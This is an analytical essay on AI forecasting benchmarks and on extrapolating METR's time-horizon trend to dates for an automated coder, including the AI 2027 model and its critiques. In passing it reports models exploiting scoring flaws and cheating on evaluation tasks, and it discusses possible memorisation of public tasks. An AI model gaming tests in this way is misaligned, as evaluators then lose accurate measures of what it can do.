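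AI systems also came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. The win, on 5 September 2026, was the first by an AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This is weaker evidence because a season has only about fifty questions and luck matters more in a ranking of hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

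### Was November 2026 right?

The prediction was close for ForecastBench scores. The best AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May and passed them on market questions at the end of June. The institute announced likely parity in July, four months before the prediction's central date and well within its interval. Metaculus's contest independently supports a near tie in 2026, though the professionals were still nominally ahead.

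The extrapolation also did better than the human forecasts available at the time. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Beating the baseline is harder than matching it, so these dates may still prove right, but they suggest that few people expected a tie by mid-2026.

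This only modestly supports the method. The interval was 25 months wide, and an estimate of June 2026 or June 2027 would have looked about as good. The gap was also small, which limited how far a wrong rate could shift the estimate. Even at half the assumed rate, parity would have come only about 15 months later.

The estimate also relied on the October trend, which came from models with basic prompts and no access to news, whereas the systems that drew level in July had search tools and combined several forecasts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger warned that the basic setup probably understated what AI could do. Copied market prices partly offset this error by making the starting level look better than it was. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems and would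 match top humans by the end of the year. If that is correct, the estimated date was also about right for the kind of model it was based on.

Neither the October estimate nor the July claim addresses whether AI can match today's superforecasters working as a team and updating their forecasts. To begin testing this, ForecastBench would need new human forecasts on the same questions that AI systems receive.

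### Can AI systems forecast AI progress?

If AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters, people could use these systems to predict when AI will cross a given threshold. But matching superforecasters is a low standard on this subject, since they badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

One question from an earlier Metaculus season asked how Metaculus's own bots would do in a quarterly cup. Metaculus reports that the professionals gave the eventual outcome a probability of 0.7% and the bots gave it 81%. The professionals had seen that the bots were in 277th and 299th place and expected them to stay there. The bots were right even though they had failed to find their current rank, the most relevant fact available, and relied on a general assumption that AI was improving. Under Metaculus's scoring rule, a difference this large on a single question amounts to 475 points,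 enough to change the average over 100 questions by almost five points.

AI systems' results on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to predicting when AI will cross capability thresholds. Most of the questions that have resolved so far had short horizons and plenty of data. Forecasters get little feedback on a threshold several years away, and its date depends on conditions such as continued investment. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement but thought that AI systems were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters. They were preparing a new test.

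## METR's time horizon and its doubling time

Forecasts of when AI will complete month-long software projects must cover a much larger gap than the ForecastBench estimate did, and many do so by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. The horizon of the best model of late 2025 had to grow about thirtyfold to reach a working month. That would take between just over one year and nearly three, depending on the doubling time a forecaster assumes.

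METR measures tasks by how long they take humans because this time is a good predictor of which tasks a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) suggests that it is predictive because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills each step required.

### From test runs to a horizon

The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's HCAST collection supplies 157 of the tasks, 66 are very short software tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research.

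To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled contractors to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody attempted the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length.

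Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary.

METR fits a separate curve to each model's results, using the same S-shaped function σ as the Epoch Capabilities Index:

success rate = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

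Here t is how long the task takes a human. METR fits the other two numbers, h and β, to make the observed passes and failures as probable as possible. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The bracket equals 1 at a success rate of 50%, so the horizon is h. At 80%, the bracket equals 0.25, so the slope β determines how far the 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon.

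On METR's older suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.093, so 0.25^(1/β) = 0.093, which gives 1/β = 1.71 and β ≈ 0.58. The 50% horizon and β are enough to calculate the curve's predicted success rate for a task of any length.

| Task length in human time | Predicted success rate, Claude Opus 4.5 |
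|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is shallow. Success falls from 80% to 50% only when a task is about eleven times as long. The ends of the curve are much less certain than the middle, so the formula's 99% horizon of about seven seconds should not be taken literally. In a note METR published about nine months after the original paper, one of the paper's main authors estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If broken tasks kept every model's success rate below 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

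Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for models that were the best at the time, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. To get confidence intervals, METR randomly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts many times and repeats the calculation.

### Three doubling times from one series

In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite. The table gives seven of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

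| Model | Released | 50% horizon, old suite (minutes) | 50% horizon, new suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 [44–144] | 101 [58–170] |
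| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] |

The intervals for neighbouring models overlap heavily, so the series doesn't show whether GPT-5 was really better than o3. But the growth over the whole period is clear, because the horizon rose about ninetyfold while a typical interval spans a factor of about four.

The time horizon's growth rate depends on the year it is measured from. METR published three doubling times for the new suite, and each implies a different date for reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. From Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 31.3, or 4.97 doublings, to reach 167 hours (10,020 minutes).

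| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The dates are 17 months apart although they share a starting point and a threshold. Statistical error adds further uncertainty. The doubling time since 2023 has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which alone could shift the September 2027 date to anywhere from May 2027 to February 2028. METR gave no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

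A pause in progress explains much of the difference between the two shorter windows. The two GPT-4 versions of 2023 have almost the same horizon on the new suite, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached only about five minutes. A trend that starts in 2023 includes this slow period, while one that starts in 2024 includes only the end of it, followed by the rapid gains of the reasoning models. A forecaster could therefore get an earlier or later date by choosing the window.

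The results also depend on the task suite. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Using the old suite's time horizon of 289 minutes and doubling time of 165 days moves the September 2027 date to March 2028. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which is the stretching Costa measured between the two versions. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers the new suite better overall.

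Estimates of the doubling time over short periods also change quickly as new models arrive. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 to that point, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Five months later, after a few more models and a revised task suite, METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024.

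Farmer and Lafond's backtest supports using long windows only where the underlying rate is roughly constant, and there is a plausible reason why the rate for AI changed. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share. If so, the doubling time since 2024 describes the recent past well but may be too short for a forecast several years ahead.

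### How uncertain the level is

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR has timed humans on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. This is still an improvement on the old suite, which had 14 tasks that long. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate with the old suite to 2.3 times with the new one.

The human times depend on conventions as well as measurements. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task may take longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts and found horizons 28% to 47% longer. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about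 25%. Timing top engineers, or people who already knew the project, would lower them, because both groups would be faster than METR's contractors.

As models approach the longest tasks in the suite, statistical choices affect the horizon estimates more. On 3 March 2026, for example, METR removed a penalty on steep curves from its fitting procedure. The penalty had made every fitted curve a little too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon for the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's 320 minutes fell by the full 20%, the dates above would be one to two months later.

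METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
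| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors in the task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour result is counterintuitive because extra successes lower the model's horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which keeps it above 50% for longer. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours.

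Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, so success on those tasks makes a model look more capable than it is. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding artificial noise to the lengths, recording how the horizon changed, and extrapolating backwards to no noise. The method is rough, and for frontier models in general, METR couldn't rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

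The difference between Opus 4.6's performance on public and private tasks could suggest that it had seen the answers to the public ones. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of these five, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in none of its attempts at one, a quarter at another and half at the third. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere, so METR considers the scores legitimate. A handful of tasks can change a time horizon by 40% even if nothing is wrong with them.

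Testers also have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. In June 2026, this decision affected METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR didn't regard its figures as robust. Suppose a model passes six of ten runs on tasks of a certain length, but cheats in two of the six. Its success rate is 60% if those two runs count as successes, 50% if they are dropped and 40% if they count as failures. With a slope of 0.6, going from 40% to 60% makes the 50% horizon almost four times as long.

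These uncertainties shift the projected date of a distant threshold less than the choice of window does. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours, it was 1.2 doublings lower, which delays the projected crossing of any later threshold by three to eight months, depending on the doubling time.

### Whether the slope is more reliable

An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves every point up by the same distance on the logarithmic scale. ErnestScribbler tested this by including the uncertainty in human times throughout METR's calculation. A systematic timing error the size of the usual difference between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

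The slope is more vulnerable to errors that affect only long tasks. METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so a consistent error in estimating those times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. In METR's series, the best horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes between February and November 2025, doubling every 113 days. By a rough calculation, if the estimated lengths of long tasks were double the true lengths and Opus 4.5's true horizon was 160 minutes, the doubling time over those nine months would be 193 days, almost exactly what it has been since 2019.

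METR could instead have underestimated how fast the horizon grew. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger contractors. If it had, long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures suggest.

Another problem is that each doubling may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

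From GPT-4's November 2023 version to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, horizons rose from 3.6 to 60 minutes, doubling about every 117 days, but much of that rise was in the easy range. The later doublings, up to Opus 4.5, were harder and came just as fast. Progress in 2025 may therefore have accelerated more than the doubling times suggest, if it is measured by difficulty instead of human time. For the same reason, how quickly models passed the first half hour is poor evidence of how quickly they will pass 40 or 167 hours.

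### What a horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes humans, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time leaves much of the difference in how difficult tasks are for a model unexplained.

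Long tasks also have to be single pieces of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is not a 1,000-hour task in METR's sense, because many people could divide the problems among themselves. A typical long task would be repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

METR's figures apply mainly to software and research tasks. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The doubling time may therefore apply to other kinds of work better than the horizon itself.

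The horizon doesn't directly show how much work AI can automate either. Some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before it makes sense to hand them to an AI system, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to notice. According to METR's note, doubling the horizon also need not halve the human work. A model may need help half as often, but its failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

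The definition of a time horizon becomes unclear at a month or more. People normally do month-long projects with colleagues and get feedback along the way, but every METR task is self-contained and involves no repeated exchanges with a person. A model with a horizon of several years might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone, and the results can't show which.

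### Criticism and replies

Much public discussion leaves out these limits. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart on social media, often implying that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

A more substantial criticism is that any task a computer can mark is also suitable for reinforcement learning. Developers train models on large numbers of such tasks, which may improve their scores on METR's suite more than their performance on ordinary work. METR's author accepts this criticism. To avoid the bias completely, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those AI companies use for training, which would be difficult. METR also introduces a selection effect by mostly designing tasks that current models can't do but might be able to do within a year or two.

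OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark raises a further doubt. It consists of paid freelance programming jobs, and the price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success. METR's note says the reason is unclear. Prices may be a poor measure of hours, or how long a task takes humans may predict how hard it is for AI only on some kinds of task.

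*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Its estimates are about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, less than a thirtieth of what extrapolations of METR's series suggest. Part of this gap was predictable because, as Naam notes, a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. Naam also compares the company data with extrapolated horizons rather than with measurements of the same models. The criticism is strongest when applied to the use of the horizon as a description of everyday work. It is compatible with continued progress, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on the company's internal two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

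When critics question the precision of individual horizons, METR's author defends the slope of the trend instead. The tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so it hardly matters for the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. He stands by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the original extrapolation to a 167-hour horizon in 2030. His argument supports the long-run trend well, but not the doubling time since 2024, which comes from fewer models and depends heavily on the longest tasks.

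### The trend as a forecast for 2026

The trend was a more accurate guide to 2025 than some people's expectations of faster progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on the suite METR used then.

Forecasts of slower growth did worse for 2026. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to a median of 24 hours in case growth had accelerated, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra doesn't take that figure literally, but it led her to raise her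 forecast to more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. She warned that the concept of a time horizon begins to break down at such lengths.

The three doubling times of January 2026 can be checked in the same way, by extending each from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| | Doubling in 196.5 days | Doubling in 130.8 days | Doubling in 88.6 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 7 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours | about 12 hours |
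| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | 8 hours | 10 hours | 14 hours | at least 16 hours |
| End of 2026 | 22 hours | 45 hours | 124 hours | |

Both results exceeded even the fastest trend, but neither is strong evidence for it. Confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so Opus 4.6's result is compatible with all three forecasts. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable, so that model's result is only a lower bound. By then, the suite had too few hard tasks to show which doubling time was right.

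### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on a revised set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models that bear on how far AI can speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

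*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, rounded and based on a changed task suite, so they can only be compared approximately with the January estimates.

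A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. This is between the 89 days that METR had reported for the period since 2024 and the 131 days for the period since 2023, so it does not show the slowdown that the LessWrong post predicted for 2026 or 2027. If a working week means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, Astra's horizon is also between the 24 and 49 hours that those two trends imply for its September release. The trend since 2019 implies only 14 hours.

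The same assumptions give a new date of around April 2027 for the 167-hour threshold, because reaching it from 40 hours takes 2.1 doublings, or about seven and a half months from Astra's release. By the end of 2026, the horizon would be about 85 hours, far above Cotra's first forecast and slightly below her revised one. If the estimate of Astra's horizon were off by a factor of two, the April date would move 3.6 months earlier or later.

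Models did poorly on the new open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the broader tests, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results didn't surprise him. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Month-long projects usually involve such choices, so a model could reach a time horizon of 167 hours on tasks a program can check well before it can carry out a month-long research project.

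## From a doubling time to a date for the automated coder

Some of the most widely read AI forecasts extend METR's trend far beyond a working month, to the point where AI could do all the coding at an AI company. In April 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake humans. Its "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. In December 2025, the group replaced the model behind the scenario with one whose central date was up to five years later. Only a small part of that change came from new evidence about AI.

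### The milestone

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an automated coder as an AI system that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. With such a system today, the company could remove its human coders and still progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The system may use 5% of the company's computing power.

AI 2027's superhuman coder had to do more, matching a company whose coders were all as good as its best coder, worked 30 times as fast, and had 30 copies each. Neither definition includes research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone for that, the superhuman AI researcher.

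The definition of the automated coder is precise, but no company is likely to run the test, because it would have to compare itself with a version of itself without AI. People may therefore still disagree long after the forecast date about whether AI has crossed this threshold.

### From five inputs to a date

A forecaster who starts from the time horizon needs five inputs: the current horizon, the horizon an automated coder would require, the doubling time, the shape of the curve, and how much AI speeds up its own development.

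AI 2027's model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of its two main forecasters, set the horizon required for an automated coder at ten years of working time, while the other, Nikola Jurkovic, set it at a month and a half. These differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take 28 months at a constant 4.5 months each.

The shape of the curve determines whether later doublings take as long as earlier ones. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then:

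time for n doublings = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the time is n × T. When d is below 1, growth is superexponential, because each doubling takes less time than the last. AI 2027's model gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve with a d of 0.9.

Ten doublings would lengthen a time horizon of about six hours to three working years. If the first doubling takes 4 months, all ten take 40 months at a constant rate, or about 26 months if each takes 10% less time than the last. The table uses the same starting point with different required horizons and growth curves.

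| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant 4 months | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 8.4 | 34 months | 24 months | 49 months |
| 3 working years | 10 | 40 months | 26 months | 64 months |
| 125 working years | 15.4 | 62 months | 32 months | 133 months |

Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. That brings the date forward by 6.3 months at a constant pace but only 2.5 months on the accelerating curve, where the last doublings are the quickest. Knowing the required horizon precisely therefore matters much less to a forecaster who is confident of acceleration than to one who expects a constant pace.

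The current horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's suite. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months if each doubling takes four months. Much of the coding at an AI company is probably harder to check, so a forecaster can't simply use the longer horizon.

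AI 2027's model included feedback from AI speeding up AI research, which made its forecast dates much earlier. Lifland's median estimates were that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. By a rough calculation, the accelerating curve would have reached a ten-year horizon in spring 2028 without feedback, whereas the model with feedback gave January 2027. On the exponential curve, feedback moved the date from about 2031 to September 2028.

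### Why the later model uses effective compute

A trend in calendar time doesn't account for changes in what drives progress, such as a chip shortage or AI speeding up research. The AI Futures Model accounts for them by relating the horizon to effective compute and separately estimating how fast effective compute will grow. Effective compute is the amount of training compute a developer would need to produce a given AI system with today's methods, and it equals actual compute multiplied by software efficiency.

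METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) starts with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If the time horizon doubles every four months at that pace, each doubling requires about 2.35 times as much effective compute. If compute growth later fell to 1.25-fold a year and software efficiency kept growing fivefold, a doubling would take 5.6 months. If AI instead raised software growth to 25-fold a year and compute kept growing 2.6-fold, a doubling would take 2.5 months. Extrapolating the calendar trend would give four months in both cases.

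This realism requires more assumptions. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 for the old model's accelerating curve. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

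| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | 2 years later |
| Updated parameters, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year later |
| Limited computing power for experiments | 1 year later |

The first row partly corrects a conceptual mistake. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. The model did not account for further improvements becoming harder to find.

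### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of AI 2027's model and its code. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) answers it in detail. The AI 2027 team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes.

One of titotal's objections is that the accelerating curve makes the time horizon infinite within a finite time. If the first doubling takes time T and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into T / (1 − d). With a T of 4.5 months and a d of 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

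The authors reply that the length of a doubling should depend on the horizon already reached, so a lower starting horizon would come with a longer first doubling. If the horizon were 7.5 minutes instead of 15, for example, the next doubling would take 5 months, and the horizon would become infinite in 50 months.

This makes sense if AI really is at an earlier stage, but not if METR has merely mismeasured today's models, because the observed doubling time would still be 4.5 months. A factor-of-two error in the starting horizon would then move Lifland's date for reaching a ten-year horizon by less than a month, compared with 4.5 months on an exponential curve. Because the accelerating curve makes the date depend very little on how good AI is now, the curve needs strong support from other evidence.

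The authors give two arguments for superexponential growth. The first is that if an AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon measured in human time is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become superexponential at some point. The second is that long tasks rely on shared skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that masters those skills should improve at many long tasks at once. titotal doubts the second argument because training data contain far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

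Even if such an AI is possible, the argument from infinite horizons doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Lifland's intuition is that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he concedes that the model's curve accelerates too much at short horizons. A later start can delay the forecast date considerably. In the example with a 4-month first doubling, if the pace stays constant until the horizon is a working month and each doubling then takes 10% less time than the last, it takes about 36 months to reach a three-year horizon. It would take 40 months with no acceleration and 26 if the acceleration began immediately.

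titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had made research slower in earlier years than it would have been without AI. The authors traced this to a coding error. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code had AI speeding up research 3.06-fold, when Lifland had intended 1.87-fold. Correcting the error moved the model's median nine months later. It also made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better, though the authors say this was largely luck.

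Together, the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors call revisions of this kind normal in a young field. But the 27-month shift is longer than the 23 months between AI 2027's publication and its date for the superhuman coder, so titotal had good reason to doubt that the model supported the date.

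The authors also accepted that a widely shared graph of AI 2027's horizon trend didn't come from the model and contained a separate error. titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The authors answered that choices such as whether to start law school depend on some view of AI's future, and that an explicit model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Their answer is a reason to publish a model, but it doesn't make the model's dates more reliable.

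### Several curves fit the same data

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's original data almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. A later reanalysis of METR's January 2026 data, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested this more thoroughly. It used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each task together, and it tried four shapes for how ability grows. All four fitted about equally well.

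| Shape of growth | One-month horizon (50%) | 125-year horizon (50%), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The month here seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours. That would explain why these dates are later than most of the dates given earlier for METR's working month of 167 hours.

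The data don't settle whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on METR's new suite doubled 6.5 times in about 32 months. That fits a constant doubling time of 5 months, but it also fits doublings that each take 8% less time than the last, shrinking from about 6.2 months to 3.9. Between the two endpoints, the horizons on the two curves never differ by more than about 35%, well within METR's confidence intervals. But the next ten doublings would take 50 months if the doubling time is constant and 25 if it keeps shrinking.

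METR staff replied that the series goes back to 2019 and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit all of it best. The post's author added the older results and again found little difference in how well the curves fit. The longer series has a visible bend, which no single smooth curve follows well.

The reanalysis also casts doubt on METR's 80% horizons, which the AI Futures Model uses. A model may solve a typical one-hour task 80% of the time but do much worse on a randomly chosen one, because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. When the reanalysis required 80% success on randomly chosen tasks, its horizons were roughly a tenth as long as METR's. A statistician who works with METR applied the same standard and got horizons about twice as long as METR's, so the size of the correction is very uncertain. The reanalysis puts the effect on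 forecasts at no more than about a year, but with a constant doubling time, its own date for a one-month horizon moves by 20 months.

### The argument for an inflection point

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. In METR's own fit, this point was far in the future.

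The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The method of comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted it to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. In minutes, a 10% miss on a two-hour horizon counts for far more than a tenfold miss on a horizon of a few seconds, so the last few models largely determine the S-curve. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same data they had used to fit it.

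Later results provide a better test. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum height at its inflection point. The horizons of o3 and GPT-5, released shortly before and after that point, were 94 and 138 minutes on the suite Ge and colleagues used, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. It was measured on a different suite, but that change can't account for a gap that large.

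Their main model is harder to reject. It treats capability as the product of a base model and the reasoning skills that developers add by further training, each following its own S-curve. The base model's curve has its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's long-run trend until July 2026 and then levels off. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon in September was far above even the long-run trend, which counts against the forecast.

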